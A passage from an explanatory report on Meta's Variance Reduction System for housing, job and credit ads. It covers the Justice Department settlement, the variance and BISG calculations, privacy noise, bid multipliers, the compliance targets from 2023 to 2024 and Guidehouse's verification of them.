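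The Constitution's limits on racial classifications bind the government rather than private companies. But Meta's agreement to the target is a weak defense here, because the government negotiated the target and a judge made the settlement a court order.

The settlement does not favor any racial group. The benchmark for each ad is the makeup of its eligible audience, so Meta has to correct an ad that reaches too few white users just as it would one that reaches too few Black users. The settlement also provides for Meta to use data on sex and race only in aggregate measurements, with safeguards against identifying individuals. These terms make the settlement easier to defend against a charge of favoritism than against a charge that it imposes a quota. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Stealth Quotas*, a general attack on remedies for AI bias, objects to distributing benefits according to groups' shares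 of the population, a practice that proportional ad delivery resembles.

The most persuasive reply is that if Meta's algorithms were already treating people differently by race, as the government alleged, correcting the result helps to end the offending practice, which is what the Supreme Court told judges to focus on. Facebook had also tried a race-neutral remedy when it removed demographic fields from Lookalike Audiences, and much of the skew remained. The objection would be stronger if the skew came mainly from rival advertisers' bids or real differences in interest, because the target would then correct more than Meta's own discrimination.

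Judge Koeltl had little reason to consider any of this, since both parties wanted him to approve the settlement. In their joint memorandum, they treated the settlement's basic legality as undisputed and did not mention the Supreme Court's warning. The case therefore did not decide how a court should rule if a white user or an advertiser challenged such a system.

### Why the settlement regulated results

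The settlement specified which groups Meta had to measure and what it had to compare them with, but not how its software should change bids, predictions or rankings. Meta could also replace BISG with another method if the system still worked reasonably well.

The government already knew something about the new machine-learning method when it agreed to the settlement. Meta said it had worked on the method with HUD for more than a year, and the settlement required the company to discuss its tests with the Justice Department every month until December 2022.

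Neither side published its reasons for regulating results, but an obvious possible reason is that the 2019 rules on inputs had limited effect. Rules about the delivery algorithm itself would have required officials to understand software that Meta controlled and frequently changed. Regulating results also let both sides avoid arguing over what caused the skew.

The arrangement also suited Meta, which could protect its trade secrets and look for the cheapest way to comply, while the reviewer checked percentages instead of judging the design.

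The drawback is that Meta only had to improve what was measured under the settlement. Suppose a landlord's ad received 6,000 impressions in group A and 2,000 in group B, and the benchmark was an even split. Meta could close the gap by giving group B 4,000 more impressions, or by cutting group A's impressions by 4,000 without showing the ad to anyone new.

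## 2023: how the Variance Reduction System works

Meta started using the Variance Reduction System (VRS) for American housing ads in January 2023. It described the design in a technical paper that month, and Timmaraju and 11 other Meta employees gave a more detailed account at a data-mining conference in August. Outsiders know little about the system beyond what these papers disclose, and advertisers get no information about how it affects their campaigns, according to Imana and colleagues.

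VRS is a feedback loop. For each ad, it works roughly like this:

1. The advertiser labels the ad as housing, one of Meta's *special ad categories*, which also include employment and financial ads. Meta also looks for housing ads without the label and refuses to run them.
2. Meta estimates the makeup of the eligible audience by gender and race, using the ads those people saw in the last 30 days.
3. The ad starts running with no correction, and Meta logs the first batch of impressions.
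4. Meta counts how many impressions went to each group, adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy, and compares the result with the eligible audience.
5. When the ad next enters an auction, the software receives a summary of the user's past activity and the direction of each gap. It then either raises the ad's bid or doesn't. In one version, it lowers the bid instead of leaving it alone.
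6. After the next batch, Meta counts again. The loop repeats until the ad stops running, when Meta takes a final measurement.

Meta uses batches of 15 impressions as an example. An ad with 15,000 impressions would go through 1,000 batches, while an ad with 150 would go through only ten, giving VRS few chances to correct its delivery. Smaller batches would allow more corrections but would reveal more about individual users. The measurements also arrive with a delay, which matters most when an ad's delivery suddenly speeds up.

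The makeup of the eligible audience in step 2 is a forecast, because Meta can't know who will open Facebook tomorrow. If a big event draws an unusual crowd, VRS may steer the ad toward the wrong mix of people. The final measurement avoids this problem by using the people who had a chance to see the ad while it ran. For the figures it reports to the government, Meta samples eligible users instead of counting them all. Its target is 6,000 per ad for each day the ad runs, according to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

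### Measuring the gap

VRS compares two shares for each group:

**Eligible ratio = impressions of all ads seen by eligible users in the group ÷ impressions of all ads seen by all eligible users**

**Delivery ratio = impressions of this ad seen by users in the group ÷ all impressions of this ad**

The settlement's "variance", which has nothing to do with the statistician's term, combines the gaps for all groups into one number:

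**Variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |delivery ratio − eligible ratio|**

The vertical bars mean that a gap counts as positive in either direction. Meta calculates variance separately for gender, with two groups, and for estimated race, with four. Suppose an apartment ad has these figures for race:

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible ratio | 15% | 20% | 55% | 10% |
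| Delivery ratio | 25% | 18% | 48% | 9% |
| Gap in percentage points | +10 | −2 | −7 | −1 |

Ignoring their signs, the gaps add up to 20 points, and the variance is half of that, or 10%. Halving the sum avoids counting each misplaced impression twice, once in the group that received it and once in the group that missed it. If the ad had 1,000 impressions, Meta could bring the variance to zero by moving 100 of them from Black users to other groups: 70 to white users, 20 to Hispanic users and 10 to everyone else.

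VRS corrects gaps in either direction, so it would steer this ad away from Black users. The single number also doesn't show how badly an ad serves a small group. If the ad had reached nobody in the "Other" group and the missing 10 points had been split between Black and white users, its variance would still have been 10%.

Timmaraju and colleagues link this measure to two standard definitions of fairness. *Equal opportunity* requires that people who qualify for something have the same chance of getting it, whatever their group. *Demographic parity* requires equal rates across groups, regardless of who qualifies. VRS works toward equal opportunity if the landlord's targeting determines who qualifies for the ad, and toward demographic parity if the targeting is only a rough guess at who might be interested.

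The second description seems to fit housing ads better. Since 2019, landlords have had to target a radius of at least 15 miles, and most people in such an area aren't looking for an apartment. Meta acknowledges that the comparison doesn't account for differences in interest within the eligible audience, and says it agreed on this baseline with the government.

### Changing the bid

VRS affects the auction through one additional term, a multiplier on the advertiser's bid:

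**Total value = value of the impression to the advertiser × VRS multiplier + ad quality score**

In the earlier two-group example, the landlord's ad was worth $20 per thousand impressions in group A and $15 in group B, and the shoe ad was worth $17 in both. The landlord's ad therefore reached only group A. A multiplier of 1.2 would raise its value in group B from $15 to $18, enough to beat the shoe ad. If VRS also applied a multiplier of 0.8 in group A, the landlord's ad would fall from $20 to $16 there and lose to the shoe ad. Once group B had seen the landlord's ad often enough, VRS would reverse the adjustments.

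A multiplier just above $17/$15, or about 1.13, would have been enough to win in group B. But VRS doesn't calculate the boost needed for each auction. It uses one fixed multiplier for every ad it raises, which Timmaraju and colleagues set from past auctions so that it would lift a housing ad to the top about 40% of the time. They set the multiplier for lowering bids so that it would send an ad to the bottom about 85% of the time. The version of VRS that does both is therefore better at withholding an ad from someone than at getting it shown.

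The boost doesn't make people in group B more likely to click, so a click there still costs the landlord about $1.13 if the landlord has to match the shoe ad's $17. Meta points out that such multipliers don't necessarily change what an advertiser pays, because the price depends on the other ads in the auction and on ad quality. That is true when the ad would have won the auction anyway. When it wins only because of VRS, someone has to cover the difference. In 2025, outside researchers tested who covers it.

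Meta's auction already used *pacing multipliers* to speed up or slow down ads so that they don't spend their budgets too quickly or too slowly. VRS adjusts the same multipliers for a different purpose, so Meta didn't have to build a new control.

### Estimating race from a surname and a ZIP code

Meta keeps no record of users' race, so VRS estimates it with BISG, the method named in the settlement. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed BISG to study racial disparities in data that don't record race. Before the settlement, *How Meta is working to assess fairness in relation to race* (Alao, Bogen and colleagues, 2021) described methods Meta was piloting to look for racial differences in how its products work.

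BISG starts with census figures on the race of people with a given surname, then adjusts them for where the person lives. The estimate for each group is proportional to:

**share of people with the surname who belong to the group × share of the group that lives in the area**

The table shows a calculation for an invented surname and ZIP code.

| | Share of people with the surname | Share of the group living in the ZIP code | Product | Estimated probability |
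|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 42% | 4 in 10,000 | 168 | 73% |
| White | 48% | 1 in 10,000 | 48 | 21% |
| Hispanic | 5% | 2 in 10,000 | 10 | 4% |
| Other | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 2% |

Dividing each of the four products by their total, 231, gives the four probabilities. Based on the surname alone, this person is slightly more likely to be white than Black, but adding the address reverses that.

Meta assigns a person to a group if the probability for that group exceeds 50%, so this person counts as Black. About 27 of every 100 people with the same surname and ZIP code would not be Black, but Meta would count all 100 as Black. If the person lived in an area where every group was equally well represented, the probabilities would be the same as for the surname, 48% white and 42% Black. Neither exceeds 50%, so Meta could not use BISG to assign the person to a group.

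A higher threshold produces fewer mistakes but leaves more people out. Guidehouse found that thresholds of 50% to 60% are common in the financial industry, and tested both ends of that range on data about 10 million invented users. Raising the threshold from 50% to 60% lowered the share of ads with a variance of 5% or less from 54.1% to 52.2%, but raised the share with a variance of 10% or less from 78.6% to 80.5%. The higher threshold would not clearly have made Meta's results look better or worse. Meta said in the first outside review that the Department of Justice published that it had settled on its threshold while working with the department.

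Guidehouse says the racial figures exclude some users, including those whose area Meta can't estimate and those in areas with fewer than 100 adults. The gender figures exclude users who don't report being male or female.

BISG normally distinguishes six groups. Meta kept the three largest (white, Hispanic and Black) and merged Asian and Pacific Islander, Native American, and multiracial users into "Other", because its privacy protections made very small groups too hard to measure. An ad that reached too few Asian users and too many multiracial users could therefore show no variance.

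A more basic limitation is that everyone with the same surname in the same ZIP code gets the same estimate. If Meta's ranking software favored white people in that group over Black people, neither VRS nor the final measurement could detect it. VRS is therefore likely to be better at correcting skew between neighborhoods than skew within them.

### Where the privacy noise enters

Exact counts could reveal something about individuals. If the number of women who had seen an ad rose from 10 to 11 after one more person saw it, that person would have to be a woman. Meta guards against this with *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to the counts so that they reveal little about any one person.

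The noise comes from a bell curve centered on zero, so it is equally likely to raise or lower a count. Timmaraju and colleagues give its spread as:

**σ = √[2 ln(1.25/δ)] × Δf ÷ ε**

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Δf is the most that one record can change a count, which is 1 because each impression adds one. Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy and more noise. Neither of Meta's papers gives the values it uses.

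Meta adds noise to each batch and then adds up the noisy counts. Suppose each batch has 15 impressions and the noise typically changes a group's count by 5. After one batch, the typical error is a third of the impressions. After 100 batches, many of the errors have canceled out, so the total is typically off by about 50 in 1,500, or 3%. After 1,000 batches, the error is about 1%. Adding noise only once, to the final total, would have left an error of 5 in 15,000, but VRS has to measure an ad while it is still running.

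Early in an ad's life, or throughout it if the ad is small, the noise can be larger than the gap VRS is meant to correct. The software may then treat a group that has seen the ad too little as one that has seen it too much, and adjust delivery in the wrong direction until later counts correct the mistake.

Meta also adds noise to the final measurement. To see how much this matters, Guidehouse had Meta process the same invented data 30 times. The average variance barely changed, at 6.37% with noise and 6.41% without. But while one ad's variance stayed between 8.25% and 8.29% in all 30 runs, another's ranged from 3.12% to 14.07%. The figures are therefore much more reliable for a large set of ads than for a single ad.

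When noise pushes a low count below zero, Meta records it as zero, which biases low counts slightly upward. If only two Hispanic users saw an ad and the noise had a standard deviation of 5, the recorded count would average about 3. A group that saw almost none of an ad's impressions would thus look slightly better served than it was. Guidehouse considered the rule reasonable because an ad can't have a negative number of impressions.

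### How the software learned whose bids to raise

Meta trained VRS with *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries different actions and learns which ones earn a reward. Such a system has three main parts: a *state* (the information the software receives before acting), a set of possible *actions*, and a *reward* that measures how well the software did.

The state consists of the user summary and the direction of the ad's gaps. The summary is a list of numbers produced by another model, which Meta trained to predict clicks from users' activity and updates daily. Timmaraju and colleagues excluded inputs that directly contain protected traits or that Meta derived from them.

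For each racial group, the software receives only a signal that the ad has reached too many or too few people. In the apartment example, white users are underrepresented by 7 points and Hispanic users by 2, but the software receives the same signal for both. It could close most of the overall gap by showing the ad to more white users, without reducing the shortfall for Hispanic users.

The basic actions are to raise the bid or leave it alone. The reward comes at the end of each batch:

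**Reward = impressions shown to underserved groups − impressions shown to overserved groups**

Suppose the next 15 impressions of the apartment ad include 3 for Black users, who have seen it too often, and 12 for everyone else. The reward is 12 − 3 = 9. If all 15 had gone to Black users, the reward would have been −15.

To produce training data, Timmaraju and colleagues built a simulator that replays real auctions from Meta's logs. They raised the bids of housing ads at random and recorded who would have seen them. They kept only the batches in which every impression followed a raised bid, because impressions that would have happened anyway gave the software no information about raising bids. They also made a copy of each batch with the underserved and overserved groups swapped, so that the software was trained equally to correct gaps in both directions.

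The reward covers a whole batch, so it doesn't show which users helped. The researchers had a neural network score each user, then added up the scores and adjusted the network until the sum matched the reward. For example, if women have seen too little of an ad, a batch with 12 women and 3 men might get a reward of 9, and one with 5 women and 10 men might get −5. If users with a certain pattern of activity are common in the first batch and rare in the second, the network learns to give that pattern a higher score. Over many batches, it learns which patterns go with being a woman.

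Once trained, the software raises the bid for any user whose score is above zero and leaves other bids unchanged. It doesn't need to plan ahead, because its choices don't affect which user appears next and don't change the measured gaps until the batch ends. Timmaraju and colleagues note that this makes standard reinforcement-learning methods unnecessarily complex for the task. Their system is closer to software that sorts users into groups after being trained only on group totals.

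Meta describes the system as trying a strategy, checking the results and moving to another if necessary. Timmaraju and colleagues describe a version in which the trained software stays the same while an ad runs, and its behavior changes only when a group moves from underserved to overserved or the reverse.

### When gender and race pull in different directions

Meta trained one controller for gender and another for race. Each votes on whether to raise the bid, and because a tie means no increase, the bid rises only if both vote for it.

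Suppose an ad has reached too few women and too many Black users. For a Black woman, the gender controller would signal an increase in the bid and the race controller would signal no increase, so the bid would stay the same. In the version that also lowers bids, the bid is cut whenever it isn't raised, so she would be less likely to see the ad than without VRS, even though it had reached too few women overall. VRS measures gender and race separately, so it doesn't track how often Black women see an ad.

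The researchers also tried giving more weight to whichever trait had the larger gap, but weighting the traits equally worked best. Meta acknowledges that a system with several goals probably can't achieve all of them perfectly, and that combinations of traits are even harder to address.

### Meta's own test results

Timmaraju and colleagues tested two versions of VRS, first in the simulator and then on live ads for two weeks. They randomly assigned the live ads to one of the versions or to a control group without VRS. They then measured what proportion of ads with at least 300 impressions had a variance above 10%. The table shows how much VRS reduced that proportion.

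| Test | Reduction for gender | Reduction for race |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, raising bids only | 84% | 51% |
| Simulator, raising and lowering bids | 92% | 68% |
| Live ads, raising bids only | 54% | 30% |
| Live ads, raising and lowering bids | 76% | 54% |

In the live test, VRS substantially reduced variance, and random assignment makes it unlikely that something else caused the reduction. The reduction was smaller than in the simulator because the real system has delays and the simulator only approximates a real auction. Most of it came in the first few days, and it leveled off after about two weeks.

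VRS did worse on race than on gender in every test. With four racial groups, ad delivery can be unbalanced in more ways, and BISG's estimates of race add errors that self-reported gender mostly avoids.

We can't tell from these percentages how many ads still had a large gap, because the paper doesn't give the share of control-group ads that had one. If 40 of every 100 ads had a racial variance above 10% without VRS, a 54% reduction would leave about 18. If the starting figure was 10, fewer than five would remain. Meta's later compliance reports are more informative here, because the settlement sets targets for the share of ads that stay within a limit.

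The paper also doesn't report how many different people saw the ads, how many clicked, or what the advertisers paid. This omission is serious because the version that lowered bids did much better than the one that only raised them, and some of its advantage must have come from showing ads less often to people in overserved groups.

Timmaraju and colleagues don't say which version Meta adopted for general use. Imana and colleagues describe the working system as adjusting bids both up and down.

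### Acting on race without receiving it

The software that changes the bids never receives a user's gender or race. Meta presents this as a privacy protection and says VRS gets only group totals. But to shift an ad toward women, VRS must raise the bid for women more often than for men, which it can do only if women's user summaries differ from men's.

During training, when women are underserved, each woman who sees the ad adds 1 to the reward and each man subtracts 1. The score that best fits the totals is therefore the probability that the user is a woman minus the probability that the user is a man. If a summary belongs to a woman 80% of the time, its score should be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The network's output is in effect an estimate of the user's gender, although it isn't labeled as one. For race, it is in effect an estimate of whether the user belongs to one of the underserved groups.

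Meta concedes that the summaries probably correlate with demographic traits, but says that the time of day, current events and many other things also influence people's behavior. They do, but the system is trained to use only the part of the summary that helps predict a person's group. If the summaries contained no information about race, VRS would be raising bids at random, and the live test would not have shown a 54% reduction. VRS depends on the same indirect clues that undermined the 2019 restrictions on Lookalike Audiences.

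Differential privacy doesn't prevent this kind of inference, because it limits what someone could learn about a particular person from the counts, while VRS is supposed to learn general patterns, such as which habits are more common among women, and apply them to everyone. Meta (2023) said it was also considering scrambling the user summaries with a secret mathematical rotation, which would make it harder for an attacker to work out how Meta had created them but leave the patterns intact for VRS.

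The design still has privacy benefits. Meta doesn't need to keep a list of users by race, which an employee could misuse or a hacker could steal, and an engineer who inspected VRS would find scores instead of racial labels. But it would be misleading to call the system blind to race or gender, because it treats users differently based on the group each probably belongs to. Meta compares VRS to an employer that measures the diversity of its workforce, changes how it recruits and measures again, but the comparison leaves out this difference in treatment.

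Using proxies also makes the corrections less accurate. A woman whose activity resembles most men's will tend to get a low score when women are underserved, so she may continue to miss the ad while other women see more of it. Meta could avoid this for gender by using the gender people list in their profiles. Meta cites researchers who argue that using demographic data directly might produce fairer results, but it notes that the law may not allow this. The indirect method may be easier to defend in court, but it doesn't remove the legal objection to adjusting delivery by race, since the purpose is the same.

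### The ranking model stays the same

VRS acts after Meta's models predict who will click, and it doesn't change those predictions. If a model wrongly predicts that Black users won't be interested in a certain kind of home, the same error will recur with the next ad, and VRS will have to start correcting it again after the first batch. The bid adjustment can hide such an error without anyone having to find its source.

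This approach also has advantages. Meta says VRS works the same way whatever caused the gap, including rival bids, a surge in traffic or chance, because these causes are hard to separate. Retraining the click model would not reduce a gap caused by rivals' bids. Meta can also update its hundreds of ranking models without redesigning VRS each time.

In a separate effort, Meta said it was removing some of the models' inputs for housing, employment and credit ads in the United States and Canada. These inputs used protected traits from people's profiles, had names suggesting such traits, or relied on the interest categories Meta had banned in 2019. Its list of protected traits included race, religion, smoking and legal marijuana use. Removing these inputs alone probably did little to reduce skew, judging by the results for Special Ad Audiences. Meta was also checking whether its models overestimated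 or underestimated some groups' interest, which would address the cause more directly, but it reported no results.

### Extending VRS to job and credit ads

The settlement required VRS only for housing ads, but in October 2023 Meta also started using it for employment and credit ads in the United States, and said it would use it for housing and employment ads in Canada by the end of the month, according to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). Meta had reported in its technical paper that it could estimate race only in the United States, so the Canadian version may have covered fewer traits. Meta also planned to add age, split into under 40 and over 40, but left it out of the first launch.

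These additions were not subject to the settlement's targets or outside review, and in 2025 independent tests found a weaker effect on job and credit ads than on housing ads.

The eligible audience is also a more questionable benchmark for these ads. The eligible audience for a nursing job ad may include everyone in a region, though few of them are nurses. American employment law takes qualifications into account when comparing groups, and credit law does the same with people's finances, but VRS considers neither. Meta also asks whether it should show a job ad evenly to two groups if one is much less interested, since each extra impression may displace an ad for a job the person would prefer.

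## 2023 to 2025: the compliance targets and what the outside reviewer checked

In January 2023, Meta and the Justice Department agreed on how well VRS had to work. They did not limit the variance of any single ad. Instead, they set the share of housing ads that had to stay within a threshold, and called that share *coverage*:

**Coverage = housing ads with a variance at or below the threshold ÷ all housing ads counted in the reporting period**

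Suppose Meta counts 1,000 housing ads over four months, and 810 of them have a racial variance of 10% or less. Coverage for race at the 10% threshold is then 81%. Coverage would be the same whether the other 190 ads had a variance of 11% or 60%.

### Eight targets, raised in three steps

The two sides set targets for sex and for estimated race, each at thresholds of 5% and 10%, with one set for all ads with at least 300 impressions and another for ads with more than 1,000. The targets rose twice during 2023, and the December targets applied until the settlement's end in June 2026.

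| Ads counted | Trait and variance threshold | By April 30, 2023 | By August 31, 2023 | From December 31, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| | Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% |
| | Race, 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| | Race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| | Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
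| | Race, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| | Race, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |

In its letter giving the judge these figures, the US Department of Justice (2023) said that ads with more than 1,000 impressions made up the vast majority of housing ads on Meta's platforms. These ads have higher targets, which makes sense because VRS has more chances to correct an ad that is shown more often. Ads with fewer than 300 impressions have no target.

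The race targets are much looser than the sex targets. From December 2023, up to 19% of the larger ads could have a racial variance above 10%, compared with 8.3% for sex. In its own tests, Meta had also found VRS less effective on race than on sex. The letter does not explain how the two sides chose these levels, or show how many ads would have met them without VRS.

The rules for counting ads also changed in 2024. In 2023, Meta counted only ads that started and ended within the same four-month period, so an ad that ran from April 20 to May 10 counted in neither period. From 2024, an ad counted in the period when it ended, regardless of when it started. The 2023 results therefore leave out the longest campaigns, and the two years' results cover slightly different kinds of ads.

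### Five periods, no missed targets

About a month after each period ended, Meta reported its coverage to the government and to Guidehouse, the outside reviewer. Guidehouse issued its own report about a month later. Five of these reports are public, and their results are as follows:

| Ads counted | Trait and variance threshold | Jan. 10–Apr. 2023 | May–Aug. 2023 | Sept.–Dec. 2023 | Jan.–Apr. 2024 | May–Aug. 2024 | Final target |
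|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 10% | 87.6% | 93.5% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| | Sex, 5% | 78.1% | 86.7% | 83.8% | 84.2% | 86.3% | 78.3% |
| | Race, 10% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% | 83.8% | 80.1% |
| | Race, 5% | 52.1% | 57.6% | 58.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% | 56.8% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex, 10% | 89.7% | 94.5% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 95.1% | 91.7% |
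| | Sex, 5% | 81.6% | 89.1% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 89.0% | 84.5% |
| | Race, 10% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 85.5% | 81.0% |
| | Race, 5% | 56.7% | 61.6% | 63.4% | 64.3% | 68.8% | 61.0% |

Meta met all eight targets in every period. In the first two periods, its smallest margin was for race at the 5% threshold among the larger ads, where it beat the target by 2.4 and then 4.1 percentage points. For race at the 10% threshold among ads with at least 300 impressions, Meta beat the target by 5.9 points in the first period, according to Guidehouse, and by 6.1 points in the second. By August 2023, Guidehouse's figures already matched or exceeded every target that would apply from December.

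The margins then shrank because the targets rose faster than the results. In late 2023, Guidehouse verified racial coverage of 81.3%, 1.2 points above the new target of 80.1%. Guidehouse put coverage at 81.4% in early 2024, which left the margin about the same, and at 83.8% by mid-2024, which widened it to 3.7 points.

Among the larger ads, coverage for sex at the 5% threshold fell from 89.1% to 86.9% in late 2023, just as the target rose, and the margin above the target shrank from 10 points to 2.4. Racial coverage rose noticeably in mid-2024, after the targets had stopped rising. That doesn't fit well with the idea that Meta corrected no more than it had to, though the thin margins might suggest it.

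It is also hard to tell from these results how much difference VRS made, because they begin after Meta switched it on. In Meta's live test, VRS reduced the share of ads with a racial variance above 10% by 30% or 54%, depending on the version. That share was 16.2% in mid-2024. If VRS worked as well in general use as in the test, the share would have been between 23% and 35% without it. This estimate is rough because the test lasted only two weeks and Meta may have changed the system since.

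### Recomputing Meta's spreadsheet

For each reporting period, Meta gave Guidehouse a table with one row per ad. Each row had a scrambled ad number, the ad's start and end dates, its size category, and impression totals by sex and by estimated race. Meta gave separate totals for the eligible audience and the people who saw the ad, along with the variance it had calculated.

Guidehouse turned the totals into shares, applied the variance formula and counted the ads within each threshold. Its coverage figures differed from Meta's by 0.0 percentage points for every target in every period.

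This check rules out a mistake in the final arithmetic, and it rules out Meta announcing better percentages than its own table supported. It would not detect errors in the table itself, because Meta and Guidehouse applied the same formula to the same data. For example, if a software fault had dropped impressions from late at night, when more men were online, both would have calculated the same wrong variance.

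To check the totals themselves, Guidehouse would have needed records of who was eligible for an ad, who saw it and what race Meta had estimated for each person. Guidehouse said these records were not available. Because of limits on data storage, Meta keeps the list of an ad's eligible users only briefly, before taking a sample from it.

### Invented users in place of real ones

Guidehouse tested Meta's software on invented data. For the October 2024 report, it created 10 million users and 10,000 housing ads. It drew surnames and areas from census data, took the mix of races and sexes from a public survey of Meta's users, and spread the ads over ten days. Meta ran the data through its software, and Guidehouse did the same calculations independently.

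White users made up 56.29% of the invented eligible audiences and 56.31% of Meta's samples from them. When Guidehouse and Meta each used BISG to sort users by estimated race, their counts for each group differed by at most about 0.02%. Guidehouse attributed the difference to the privacy noise that Meta adds.

This is a better test than repeating the arithmetic. It could have revealed, for instance, a sampling program that favored women or an error in how Meta combined surnames and addresses. It works only if Meta handles the invented data exactly like real data, and in at least one respect it had not. In October 2023, Guidehouse reported that Meta's calculations used a sample of at most 5,000 users. Four months later, it reported that the real system's target was 6,000 and that only the tests used 5,000. Meta, rather than Guidehouse, discovered the mistake, which did not harm the results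 because the larger sample is more accurate.

Meta found a more serious fault while following up on the same tests. The software that chose samples of eligible users often returned too few people. Meta expected almost every sample to include at least three quarters of the users it requested, but only 89.8% did between November 24 and December 31, 2023. Meta had no data on the problem for the rest of the period, so Guidehouse estimated the effect from those five weeks and applied the estimate to all four months. It concluded that Meta had still met the targets. Meta replaced the software on January 16, 2024.

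The review deserves some credit, because its questions about the invented data led to a repair in the real system. But the late 2023 result is the least certain of the five, because it had the smallest margin, a known sampling fault, and a correction based on partial data.

### The October 2024 observations

Guidehouse listed six observations in its most recent public report and judged that none changed the result. Three concerned sampling. Meta's samples had the right mix of people, but coverage based on a sample could differ from that based on the whole audience, and some samples were still smaller than Meta had requested.

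Sampling error mostly made Meta's compliance look worse than it was. Among invented ads with at least 300 impressions, Meta's samples understated coverage at the 5% threshold by about 0.6 percentage points for both sex and race. At the 10% threshold, the difference was negligible.

Guidehouse treated any sample of more than 385 users as large enough. That number comes from a standard formula for the margin of error, which should contain the true figure 95% of the time:

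**Margin of error = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]**

Here p is the share being estimated, such as the share of women, and n is the number of people in the sample. If p is 50%, a sample of 385 gives a margin of 5 percentage points. This is a common standard for opinion polls, but it's too imprecise for a test with a 5% threshold. Even if an ad reached men and women in the right proportions, a 5-point error in the estimate of its eligible audience would give it a variance of 5%. Meta's usual sample of 6,000 is much more suitable, with a margin of about 1.3 points. Meta also takes a new sample every day, so some errors cancel out over a long campaign.

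Few ads had such small samples. In mid-2024, about 99.5% had more than 385 users in every daily sample. To test the worst case, Guidehouse treated some of the affected ads as if they had failed both thresholds, and racial coverage at 10% fell by only 0.1 percentage points. Its description of which ads it chose is confusing, because it changed only about 0.01% of all ads. But even if it had counted the whole remaining 0.5% as failures, Meta would still have met every target.

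#### How noise can help or hurt

Privacy noise usually makes the gap between an ad's actual and eligible audiences, called variance, look larger. If the two audiences match perfectly, any random change to the counts creates a gap. If the gap is already large, noise is about as likely to shrink it as to widen it. Meta therefore argued that noise raises variance on average, and supported this by adding noise to data 100 times and measuring the change.

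The effect of noise on coverage depends on how many ads have a variance near a threshold. In the first review, Guidehouse used invented ads, about 31% of which had a variance within one percentage point of 5%. Noise pushed so many of them above 5% that coverage at that threshold fell from 54.2% to 32.9%. By October 2024, Guidehouse had modeled its invented ads on the variances of real ones, and noise raised coverage by about 0.6 percentage points at both thresholds for ads with at least 300 impressions.

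Guidehouse identified two situations in which noise could help Meta. In one, more ads sit just above a threshold than just below it, so noise moves more of them into compliance than out of it. Guidehouse checked the real ads from mid-2024 and found more just below each threshold than just above it. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the variances it checked already included the noise, so some of the ads just below 10% may have been above it before Meta added noise.

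The other situation involves Meta's rule that a noisy count can't fall below zero. Suppose 11% of an ad's eligible impressions belong to Hispanic users, but none of its 300 impressions go to them. If the other groups share the excess, the ad's variance is 11%, and it fails the 10% test. Suppose also that the noise typically changes a count by 10. Because Meta records every negative result as zero, it would record an average of about 4 Hispanic impressions that never happened, or 1.3% of the new total. Leaving aside noise in the other groups' counts, the variance would fall to about 9.7%, and the ad would pass.

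The same 4 impressions would hardly matter in an ad with 10,000 impressions, so the rule helps most with small ads that reach almost no one in a small group.

Guidehouse also defended the rule by noting that published work on privacy noise recommends it. That is a good reason to use the rule, but it doesn't show that Meta's coverage was unaffected. Guidehouse did not report how many real ads had counts low enough to be affected. If noise raised real coverage by 0.6 points, as it did in the invented data, it would account for a small part of the 3.7-point margin in mid-2024 but about half of the margin in late 2023, before Guidehouse had identified the problem.

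#### Doubtful race estimates and missing impressions

Coverage also depends on the BISG threshold. In the invented data, the stricter 60% threshold lowered coverage at the 5% variance level by 1.9 points, nearly as much as the 2.0 points by which Meta beat the corresponding target in late 2023.

Guidehouse judged Meta's 50% threshold reasonable because it is common practice. A stronger argument for keeping it is that Meta was already using it when it agreed to the targets, so changing the threshold afterward would be unfair. Neither argument shows that BISG classifies Meta's real users correctly, and Guidehouse had no record of those users' race to compare with the estimates.

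The last observation was that the calculations left out some impressions. The race and sex totals excluded different users, and Meta also excluded impressions from the race totals if an ad's audience contained fewer than ten people, so the two totals for the same ad could differ. The totals for the people who saw the ad differed by more than 20% for 1.67% of ads, and the totals for the eligible audience differed by that much for 0.43% of ads.

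Guidehouse again counted all of these ads as failures, as a worst case. Racial coverage at 10% fell from 83.8% to 83.0% among ads with at least 300 impressions, and it stayed at 83.0% when Guidehouse also counted the ads with small samples as failures. Meta would still have met every target.

This was a sensible way to handle missing data, but it covered only the ads that Guidehouse had flagged. Guidehouse would not have flagged an ad with 15% of its impressions missing from the racial totals. It also would not have flagged an ad with 30% missing from both totals, because the two would still have matched. Guidehouse did not publish the overall share of impressions that Meta left out.

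### Problems outside the review

The agreement between Guidehouse's figures and Meta's also depended on Meta including every ad that belonged in the table, which it had not always done. In June 2024, Guidehouse reported that Meta had left out some ads that advertisers had labeled as both housing and another category, such as credit. VRS had run on these ads. Guidehouse recalculated coverage with them included, and Meta still met the targets.

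Ads that Meta failed to identify as housing ads would have been harder to find. They would not have appeared in the coverage table, and Meta's separate reports on such errors covered only a sample of ads.

The table had no columns for what advertisers paid, how many people clicked or how many different people saw each ad. Guidehouse therefore could not tell whether Meta had closed a gap by showing an ad to more people in one group or fewer in another. Guidehouse also did not buy test ads, so it had no independent measure of who saw an ad.

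### Was the reviewer independent enough?

John Albert, a journalist who had worked for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems, criticized the first review in 2023. In *Don’t count on Meta’s new AI system to solve discriminatory ads*, he argued that gaps in the published figures made it hard to tell whether VRS worked. He also warned that auditors have a reason to please the companies that hire them, because they want to keep the contract.

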